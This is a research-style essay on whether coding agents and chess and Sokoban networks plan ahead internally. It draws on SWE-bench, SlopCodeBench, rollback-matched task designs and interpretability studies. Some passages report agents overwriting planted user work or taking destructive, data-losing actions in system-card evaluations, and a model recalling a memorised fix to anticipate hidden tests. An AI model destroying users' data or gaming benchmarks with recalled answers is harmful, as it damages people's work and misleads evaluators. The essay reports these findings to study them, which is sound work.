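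The difference between models was greatest on the longer tasks. GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes and 26% of those rated at one to four hours, while Opus 5 solved 98% and 90%. Better foresight could explain part of this difference, but longer tasks also require reading more code and getting more edits right, and the one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks.

These scores show that strong models can solve SWE-bench tasks without explicit search. The tasks may still require lookahead, which a model in a reactive loop might do internally or in its chain of thought.

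### The effective horizon

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) develops a measure of how far ahead an agent has to look. It covers 155 environments, mostly Atari and other simple video games, whose states can be listed in full.

Suppose an agent tries each available action once and then acts at random until the end of the game. Repeating this many times gives the average reward that follows each action. In about two thirds of the environments, always taking the action with the highest average was optimal, so an agent could play perfectly by looking one step ahead and assuming random play afterwards. In other environments, it may have to try every sequence of $k$ actions before the random play begins. If there are $A$ possible actions, and $m_k$ is the number of random continuations per sequence needed to find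 an optimal policy at least half the time, the effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k\,(k + \log_A m_k).$$

The number of steps needed to find an optimal policy this way grows in proportion to $A^H$, or in the worst case $A^T$, where $T$ is the full length of the task.

The duration bug can serve as a small example. Suppose there are two possible edits, the agent picks one at random, and a test run shows whether it was right. If it was wrong, the agent restores the file and picks at random again, so each mistake costs one extra edit and test run. Let $r$ be the number of extra rounds it can afford. If the first edit is right, the agent succeeds. If the first edit is wrong, it fails only if every later pick is wrong too, so its chance of success is $1 - 2^{-r}$. The difference is

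$$D = 2^{-r}.$$

$D$ is 1 with no spare rounds, 0.5 with one, and about 0.03 with five. The agent is right half the time, so a two-sample search over the first edit with a ranker of $q = 0.9$ gains $0.25 \times 0.8 \times D$, which is 20 points with no spare rounds and 0.6 points with five. An agent that remembered which edit had failed would need only one spare round to reduce $D$ to zero.

The effective horizon in this example is 1, no matter how many rounds there are, because only the last round can cause a failure and the agent needs to look just one edit ahead there. Suppose instead that a task has ten permanent choices between two options, and all ten must be right. Random play then succeeds once in 512 tries after a correct first choice and never after a wrong one, so the effective horizon is about ten, the full length of the task.

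SWE-bench grades only the final patch, but a task with a late reward can still have a short horizon. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, the horizon is short even though all the reward arrives at the end, because each correct action adds to the total and random play afterward is enough to show which action is better. A SWE-bench grade is all or nothing, so the horizon probably depends mostly on whether the agent can repair its mistakes.

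The effective horizon of SWE-bench tasks may not have been measured. Calculating it exactly requires a complete list of states and actions with predictable results, which isn't feasible for a code repository with a command line. Laidlaw and colleagues also replaced random play with trained policies in some of their calculations. The equivalent for a coding agent would be the action oracle described earlier, with the agent finishing the task. The result would then depend on the agent as well as the task, since an agent that repairs its mistakes well needs less foresight.

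Undoing a mistake can also be harder than in the example, because there are limits on restoring a container, as Zainullina and colleagues describe. More importantly, the example assumes that tests expose the wrong edit.

### Taking the tests away

If strong agents succeed mainly by running tests and repairing what fails, they should do much worse without tests. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Run or Not to Run* on 200 SWE-bench tasks with Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.5), Codex (running GPT-5.2) and OpenCode, an open-source agent (running Qwen2.5-Coder-32B). In the strictest condition, they told the agents not to run tests or project scripts and left out the software the projects needed to run. The agents could still search, read and edit the code.

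Being able to run code made almost no difference. In one comparison, Claude Code solved 63% of the tasks without running code and 64% with unrestricted access. The average difference for the two commercial agents was 1.25 points, and OpenCode solved about 10% either way. None of the differences was statistically significant, but 200 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point change takes about 1,200 tasks when each condition needs fresh runs. Still, the results show that these agents didn't depend on test feedback for most of their successes.

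Other evidence supports this. Lin and colleagues found that the commercial agents finished 54% to 66% of cases with a single edit, so no later edit could have corrected the first. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on attempts made without running code scored 49.1% on SWE-bench.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied the tests that agents write for themselves in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. For four models, they also changed the prompt to encourage or discourage new test files. This changed the number of solved tasks by 0 to 13 out of 500, again with no significant difference. Changing the prompt is a weaker intervention than Lin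 and colleagues' because the agents could still run the project's existing tests and didn't always follow the new prompt.

So correcting code in response to tests seems to explain little of strong agents' success on SWE-bench. That partly rules out one alternative to internal planning, but several remain. The agents may have compared edits in their chain of thought (GPT-5.2 ran at its highest reasoning setting), applied a learned habit, or reproduced a memorized fix, or the bug may have had an obvious fix. They could also have corrected mistakes by rereading their code, which the experiment allowed.

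### Why agents' own tests catch so little

Test feedback can help only if it reveals an error. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failures had passed the checks the agent chose to run. Xia and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4o, which wrote tests that reproduced the bug for 213 of 300 tasks. Only 94 of those tests passed when the maintainers' own patch was applied.

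*ExecCritic* (2026) measures how much an agent would benefit from better tests. The agent first writes a patch without test feedback, then revises it using results from either model-written tests or the hidden tests for the bug.

| Agent and benchmark | No test feedback (%) | Own model's tests (%) | Hidden tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
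| Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 69.4 |

Feedback from hidden tests cut GPT-5.6's failures by 44% on Verified and 31% on Pro. Feedback from tests that GPT-5.6 wrote cut them by 23% and 2%. Qwen did worse with its own tests, but tests written by GPT-5.6 raised its score to 65.3%. The agents could therefore fix many of their mistakes once tests exposed them, and the usual difficulty was finding them. Some of the gain from hidden tests may not come from correcting errors, since those tests can reveal requirements missing from the bug report.

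So $D$ may not be small even when edits are easy to undo. If an agent adds the special case and tests only durations, it will submit the wrong fix no matter how many tests it runs. Search could then help a great deal if its ranker detected the interval problem.

Agents also do many of their test runs on patches they don't go on to change. *Done, But Still Working* reports that Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed, and that these commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that kept rerunning the same tests after a clear result without editing the patch. Many test runs are therefore poor evidence that an agent reached its solution by correcting earlier attempts.

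### Exploration instead of prediction

An agent can also avoid a mistake by finding the relevant fact before it edits. In the duration example, if the agent searches for all of the helper's callers and finds the interval function, it doesn't have to foresee a failing interval test.

This kind of investigation is associated with success on SWE Atlas, a set of 284 tasks from the company Scale that involve answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising code. In *SWE Atlas is Complete*, Siegel (2026) reports that stronger agents explored more in all three parts. In the reorganising tasks, success correlated strongly with finding every file that needed a change. Models also explored, searched and ran code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their developers' own scaffolds as in a generic one, and scored noticeably higher there.

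These are correlations, and a more capable model might both explore more and write better code. An agent might explore out of foresight, because it predicts that changing a shared function will affect other functions, or out of a habit of searching for callers before any edit. Comparing how much agents explore won't distinguish these two explanations.

SWE Atlas is in some ways a better test of search than SWE-bench Verified, because there are more failures to fix and more variation between attempts to exploit. When Siegel's article appeared, no system had scored above 50%, and models were two to three times as likely to solve a task at least once in three attempts as to solve it all three times.

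### Ceilings and flawed tests

At 97.0%, Opus 5 fails 15 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so even a perfect search could add only 3 points.

Flawed tests can cap scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular implementation; in one task, they imported a function by a name that the bug report never mentioned. Others checked for behaviour that the report didn't request. If those 82 tasks were impossible to solve from the information given, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Many of the search experiments on models that scored 75% to 80% may therefore have had only a few points to gain,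 however good the search was.

A flawed test can also reduce $D$ to zero on a single task. Both the special case and the helper repair would fail if the hidden tests for the duration bug required an unmentioned function name, and both would pass if the tests didn't cover intervals. Either way, an agent with perfect foresight would do no better than one without it.

SWE-bench Pro has both problems. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Human reviewers identified tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main issue in 9.4% of all tasks, while an automated review did so in 4.1%. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified but later withdrew the recommendation.

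Even sound tests miss some consequences of a patch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the automated grader and would have rejected many of them. An agent gets no credit on SWE-bench for foreseeing problems that appear only after the hidden tests have run. Some newer benchmarks are meant to correct this by making early choices affect later work.

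### Fixes the model has seen before

The tasks in SWE-bench come from public code, and half of those in the Verified set date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original patch or exact details of the bug report for some tasks. Lin and colleagues tried to control for this by including a Qwen model trained before SWE-bench Verified came out. This control is weak because the bugs and their fixes were public long before the benchmark.

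The scores suggest that exposure matters. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have guessed some of the missing requirements from the libraries' conventions, but memorized fixes are a plausible explanation for many of the other passes.

Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, though they already considered the risk of exposure high. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rated the benchmark "Flawed".

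In the toy model, a remembered fix gives the agent a $p$ close to 1, so search can add almost nothing. Remembering a fix can also look like foresight in the agent's reasoning. One Django task required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It correctly predicted a consequence of its edit, but by recalling what Django's developers had already done.

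## Coding tasks in which early choices have late costs

A SWE-bench task ends with one patch, so the agent never has to build on its own design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to keep extending their own programs as new requirements arrived. An early decision can then make later work harder, so foresight could help more than it does on SWE-bench.

### Extending the same program

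The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty directory. At each later checkpoint, it gets a further specification and the code it wrote before, but not its earlier conversation.

One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only text searches in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches for patterns in the structure of code, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints, while one that keeps each language in its own module can mostly add modules.

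The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the architecture. The agent never sees the tests. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and for earlier ones. The isolated rate excludes the earlier tests, and the core rate counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of the checkpoints. Newer models have barely improved on this. The highest strict rate on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, which uses the same problems, is GPT-6 Astra's 16.3%, a gain of three checkpoints out of 196. The leaderboard doesn't show whether any model has solved a whole problem.

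These low rates don't directly measure poor foresight, because old tests carry over and one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail the strict criterion. Agents also failed often at the first checkpoint, before they had any earlier design to build on. The core rate there averaged 64.6%, 2.5 times the isolated rate, which implies that only about 26% of programs passed every test. By the last checkpoint, the core rate had fallen to 35.5% and the implied isolated rate to about 7%. Early design choices may explain part of that decline, but the later checkpoints may also be harder.

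### A program that grows by added branches

Orlanski and colleagues measured the quality of the code separately from its correctness. Their first measure, structural erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each branch. They give each function a mass,

$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}},$$

and define erosion as the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines.

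The problem *forge*, a command-line tool for managing resources, shows how erosion happens. At the first checkpoint, Opus 4.7 wrote a main function of 38 lines. The function read the command-line options with a standard library, then selected a command with a short chain of if-statements. As the requirements grew, the agent kept adding branches to this function. By the eighth checkpoint, it had replaced the library with its own loop, in which each of seven options had two nearly identical branches, one for "--role x" and one for "--role=x". A single helper could have handled all seven options, but the agent never wrote one. Below the loop, nested branches selected among seven kinds of resource and then among the commands for each kind.

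The function grew to 240 lines, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. If every line counts as code, its mass rose from about 80 to 1,425. If the rest of the program had stayed at a mass of 400 (an invented figure), all in simple functions, erosion would have risen from 17% to 78%.

Erosion increased during 77% of attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

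For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories written mostly by people, at 13,667 points in their histories. The repositories averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as in the repositories, but this comparison is unreliable because the steps differ in size. A step in the human data is the gap between two randomly sampled commits, which may contain one small fix or months of work, while each step in the benchmark adds a substantial feature.

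### Asking for better code

Prompting improved code quality but mostly didn't stop it from declining. One prompt told agents to avoid very large functions, long if-else chains and other common faults. Across three GPT models, it lowered average erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%. Quality still usually got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint, although GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish with this prompt. The prompt also lowered the strict rate by an average of 2.4 points. A second prompt lowered it by 3.6 points. This prompt told agents to plan what they had to implement now before coding, but didn't mention later changes.

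More reasoning may have a similar effect. The leaderboard lists some newer models at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and effort | Strict (%) | Isolated (%) | Core (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3 | 32.1 | 70.9 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8 | 29.1 | 66.3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
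| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Erosion was much lower with more effort for both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, but the strict rate rose for one model and fell for the other. The two Astra runs also used different versions of the scaffold. The verbosity figures need some caution, because the leaderboard separately lists a share of wasteful lines that is higher than the verbosity score, even though the score is meant to include those lines.

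### Why the first version may be poorly structured

An agent may write code that is hard to extend because it doesn't foresee later changes, or because it foresees them but doesn't care about maintainability. These agents also weren't told to expect changes. The standard prompt was to write a program that meets the specification, with the added line "That is all you need to do." A quick program with little structure is a reasonable response. The prompt against common faults had a large effect, so the same models could write cleaner code. This suggests that at least some of the bad structure came from what the agents were asked to do.

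An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by announcing future requirements at the start. The experimenter would tell one group of agents only that the program will be extended. A second group would get all the later specifications, with instructions to implement only the first for now. A third group would get the same specifications and also be told that its grade depends on the later checkpoints. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of improvement over the standard prompt.

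| Reason for the poor structure | Told that extensions will come | Given the later specifications | Also told that later checkpoints count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't expect changes | Better | Better | Better |
| The agent can't guess which changes will come | Same | Better | Better |
| The agent doesn't value maintainability | Same | Same | Better |
| The agent can't foresee how changes will affect its code | Same | Same | Same |

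Several of these reasons could apply at once, which would give intermediate results. Better structure could also come from a general habit of writing tidy code whenever a prompt mentions the future. To test for this in the code-search problem, the experimenter could tell some agents that more languages are coming and others that the tool will have to fix code automatically. An agent that looks ahead should design its first version differently in the two cases, while an agent with only a habit of tidiness would write much the same program.

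The benchmark also hasn't shown that $D$, the toy model's measure of how much a choice matters, is large for early design choices. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018) and only a weak one with its cost (0.167). The number of lines of code predicted both better. Early design may still be important, because erosion may be a poor measure of whether a design suits the next requirement.

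SlopCodeBench makes it fairly easy to measure $D$. Only the working directory survives from one checkpoint to the next, so an experimenter can copy it and avoid most of the trouble of restoring a container. The experimenter could then have the same agent continue many times from each of several first versions, including one written by a skilled engineer who knew the later requirements. If later success hardly depended on the first version, $D$ would be small here too.

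### A matched test with and without rollback

An agent in SlopCodeBench can rewrite its whole program at any checkpoint, so early mistakes take effort to fix but aren't permanent, unlike pushing a box into a corner in Sokoban. A better test of foresight would use pairs of coding tasks that are identical except that only one permits rollback.

In an invented pair of tasks, a database stores the lengths of 10,000 bookings as text, such as "1h30". The agent has to convert them to minutes and remove the text column. A migration command does both at once, using a duration function that wrongly turns "1h30" into 60. After the migration, the agent can discover the error by comparing the total booked time with the accounts. In only one of the tasks does the database keep a snapshot that the agent can restore. In the other, the original text is gone, and the agent can't reconstruct it because 60 could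 have come from "1h" or "1h30". The agent can find out whether a snapshot exists by reading one sentence in the documentation.

An agent that foresees the danger can convert a few values by hand, copy the column, or test and repair the function before the migration. These precautions are evidence of foresight only if the agent takes them before the first sign of an error. An agent that corrects errors only after they appear will run the command, see the wrong total and try to repair the damage, which works only if there is a snapshot.

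Let $f$ be the probability that the agent takes a sufficient precaution, and $c$ the probability that it recovers from a bad migration when rollback exists. The success rate is

$$f + (1-f)c$$

with rollback and $f$ without it. In the table, all the numbers are invented and $c$ is 0.9. Agents that plan take precautions half the time when rollback exists and 90% of the time when it doesn't. An agent with a habit of caution takes them 90% of the time in both versions, and a reactive agent 20% of the time. The last two columns use an unfamiliar kind of irreversibility, for which the agent has no habit.

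| How the agent succeeds | Rollback (%) | No rollback (%) | No rollback, unfamiliar (%) | Unfamiliar, reasoning off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal planning | 95 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Written planning | 95 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Habit of caution | 99 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Reactive correction | 92 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

All four agents do well when they can roll back their changes. Without rollback, the agent that relies on correcting errors after they appear does worse than the others. The agent that relies on habit then does worse on unfamiliar tasks, and turning off reasoning hurts the agent that plans in writing but not the one that plans internally. Real agents would probably mix these methods, so the differences would be smaller.

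The search gain is less informative than these success rates. In the toy model, $D$ is 0.1 with rollback and 1 without it. With $q = 0.9$, a two-sample search for precautions would raise the reactive agent's success rate by only 1.3 points with rollback and by 12.8 points without it. It would also raise the planning agent's success rate by 7.2 points without rollback. In that case, the two agents' search gains differ by less than 6 points, while their success rates without search differ by 70 points.

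The same design works for deletion. The agent would have to clear out an old directory that contains the only copy of a file needed later, and in one version deleted files would go to a recoverable trash folder. The design also works for tasks with a limited number of queries, such as the METR task on which Opus 4.5 wasted most of its queries. The version with rollback would let the agent reset the query counter.

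### Which actions can be undone

The test depends on rollback working in one version and being impossible in the other. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a five-level classification of tool calls that helps with this, from R0, for calls such as reads that leave nothing to undo, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. In their account, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, an agent with the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change.

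They classified 536 agent tools by how hard their effects are to undo, putting 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. These labels are drafts. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, agreed with only half, and rated most of the other half as harder to undo.

Their experiments also show how a rollback can fail. Restoring a saved file can erase changes a colleague made in the meantime. The documented way to undo a git commit did not restore all the information about a merge in progress. An experimenter should therefore test the rollback in each pair before drawing conclusions from an agent's failure to recover.

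*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) comes close to using matched tasks. It sorts actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for (such as by sending a correction after an email), and those it can't repair at all. The study ran three planning and publishing scenarios, varying the tools so that 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of them either changed nothing or could be reversed exactly. But the difficulty came from users who changed their instructions partway through. The agent couldn't predict those changes, so the experiment tested its ability to recover from them rather than its foresight.

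### Caution as a trained habit

An agent may back up a database because it predicts a loss, or because its training rewarded backups. Developers do train this kind of caution. OpenAI trained its agents to undo their own changes after long sessions while protecting simulated work by users, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.5 did this much better than its predecessor on difficult test cases. But when OpenAI had both models continue recorded internal coding sessions, GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own. The habit may work best in situations similar to the training, though the card doesn't test this explanation.

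OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for an evaluation in which agents have to complete tasks without overwriting changes and data that the experimenters planted.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If both columns cover the same attempts, only about half of the attempts that avoided damage also solved the task. An agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing very little, so the combined score is the better measure. OpenAI relied on extra cautious prompts for earlier models, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that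 cause data loss.

These evaluations measure a property that matters for safety, but they can't show whether an agent foresees the damage. They have no matched version in which overwriting is harmless, and the training covers the same kind of situation as the test. Matched pairs would help somewhat, since an agent following a simple habit takes the same precautions in both versions. But an agent that plans might also back up everything because backups take little effort, and one that doesn't plan could have a more specific habit of taking precautions when it sees phrases such as "no snapshot".

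An agent would find it harder to handle unfamiliar kinds of irreversibility by habit. For example, in an invented database, reading a record could erase it. Inspecting the data first, normally a good precaution, would then destroy whatever the agent failed to save. In another task, running the test suite could permanently lock the database's structure, so the agent would have to finish the migration before testing. The documentation would state the rule plainly, without a warning, and a matched version of each task would include a command that reverses the effect.

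An agent could fail these tasks because it misunderstood the strange rule. To check this, the experimenter could ask the same model in a separate run what reading a record twice would do, and keep only the tasks it answers correctly about. An agent that knows the rule when asked but still loses the data has failed to use that knowledge when choosing its actions.

Failing to take precautions doesn't prove that an agent lacks foresight. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that common benchmarks reward agents for going ahead even when they should stop and check. An agent trained on such rewards might foresee that it could lose data and take the risk anyway. The task instructions should therefore say that losing data fails the task, and the step limit should leave enough room for checks and backups.

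## Chess and Sokoban networks with measured look-ahead

The inference depends on how much explicit search adds and whether the model looks ahead without it. None of the coding experiments described so far measures both on the same agent. Researchers have come much closer to doing so with networks that play chess and Sokoban, where the rules are exact and a board square corresponds to a known place in the network.

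### The third move in Leela's activations

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that uses a neural network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass, and playing this way it reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer, like most language models, and it processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes words. Each square has its own activations in each of the 15 layers, so an experimenter can look for information about a future move in the activations of the square where the piece will land.

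In one of their positions, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who looks ahead chooses the knight move because it sets up the rook's checkmate. A network might also choose it without looking ahead, because the position resembles others in which a similar knight move won. If the network does look ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of move.

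Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players. They removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker version of the network could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough to solve the latter. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore apply to hard tactical positions that Leela solves, and may not hold for its ordinary play.

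Their first test was activation patching:

1. Change one detail of the position, such as where a piece stands, so that Leela's preferred move changes but the weaker network's output hardly does.
2. Run Leela's network on the changed position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones, and measure how much less likely the correct move becomes.

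At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The comparison was the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

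The second test concerned attention heads, the components that move information between squares. In one head, a single weight controls how much information flows from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. In puzzles with longer lines, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of that move's landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

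Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information from the network's activations. Given the first move, the probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

These results fit the definition of internal planning well, because the activations represent a later move and interfering with them changes the move the network chooses now. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

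Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network compares alternative lines. In 609 puzzles where the network had no clear preference between two first moves, patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network's choice depends on where each line leads. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move, the player's own fourth, although the probe's accuracy at that distance was low.

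Cruz cautions that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. This doubt matters more for whether the ability would carry over to unfamiliar problems than for whether the network plans internally, because internal planning requires only that the network represents a future move and that this representation affects its choice.

### When the network overrides its own lookahead

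Lookahead can find the right move without determining the network's final output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move Leela's network would output after each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. They use the term "forgotten puzzles" for 8,648 puzzles that passed a filter like the one Jenner and colleagues used, and in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but the final output was a different move.

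The network seems to look ahead normally even on puzzles it fails to solve. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on these puzzles and found the same patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved.

A preference for safe play appears to override the solution. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%. To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose the size of the shift. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of shift raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

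A coding agent could fail similarly. In the duration example, its activations might represent that intervals will stay wrong, but a trained preference for small edits might still lead it to add the special case. To an observer, this would look like a lack of foresight, and a search with a good ranker would help a lot.

### How much tree search adds

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the full Leela engine, with its tree search, on the forgotten puzzles and on 23,601 puzzles that the network solves alone. They counted a puzzle as solved if the engine played the correct first move. With a budget of one position, the engine plays the network's top choice.

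| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten puzzles (%) | Puzzles the network solves alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 99.98 |
| 32 | 78.3 | over 99.99 |
| 128 | 92.0 | over 99.99 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 100.0 |

The first row follows from how the puzzles were selected, so neither column shows how much search improves Leela's play in general. But the forgotten puzzles show that search can add 99 points on positions where the network looks ahead, so a large search gain doesn't rule out internal planning. On the other set of puzzles, search adds nothing for the same network with the same kind of lookahead.

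The toy model helps explain the large gain. The search ranks moves using the network's own estimate of the chance of winning from each position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's network rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose, so $q$ is about 0.97 for that pair of moves. $D$ is also large, because only one move clearly wins. The network gave the correct move a median probability of 16%, and at that probability eight independent samples would include it about 75% of the time. Coding agents often have worse rankers and face choices that matter less, so their search gains could be much smaller even if they looked ahead as well as Leela does.

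Leela's policy network, like MuZero's, learns to reproduce the choices of a search, but this didn't make the search redundant. On the forgotten puzzles, the search used in training would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the network had failed to imitate it there. MuZero's small gain from search at test time is an average over whole tasks, which can hide positions where search is decisive.

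### Reading and editing plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, players can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play the game. The network carries its activations from one step to the next. It learned from rewards alone, without a simulator or a search procedure. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, and the main version updates them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

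Explicit search might still have helped on the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in 10 hours. The difference doesn't measure the gain from search, because the two systems used different networks.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Each probe computed weighted sums of the 32 activations at that square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the activations already contained information about later pushes. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.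 Early in a level, the routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one that worked.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as never used and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long route. After edits to the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels for edits to its own path and 80.6% for edits to a box's path. Edits of a similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

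These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits on standard hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. The edits seemed to work only when they didn't trap a box in an obvious way. Their probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

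It is less clear whether the network searches, in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the best. Bush and colleagues say that what it does strongly resembles a search that extends many routes in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for values attached to competing plans, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search.

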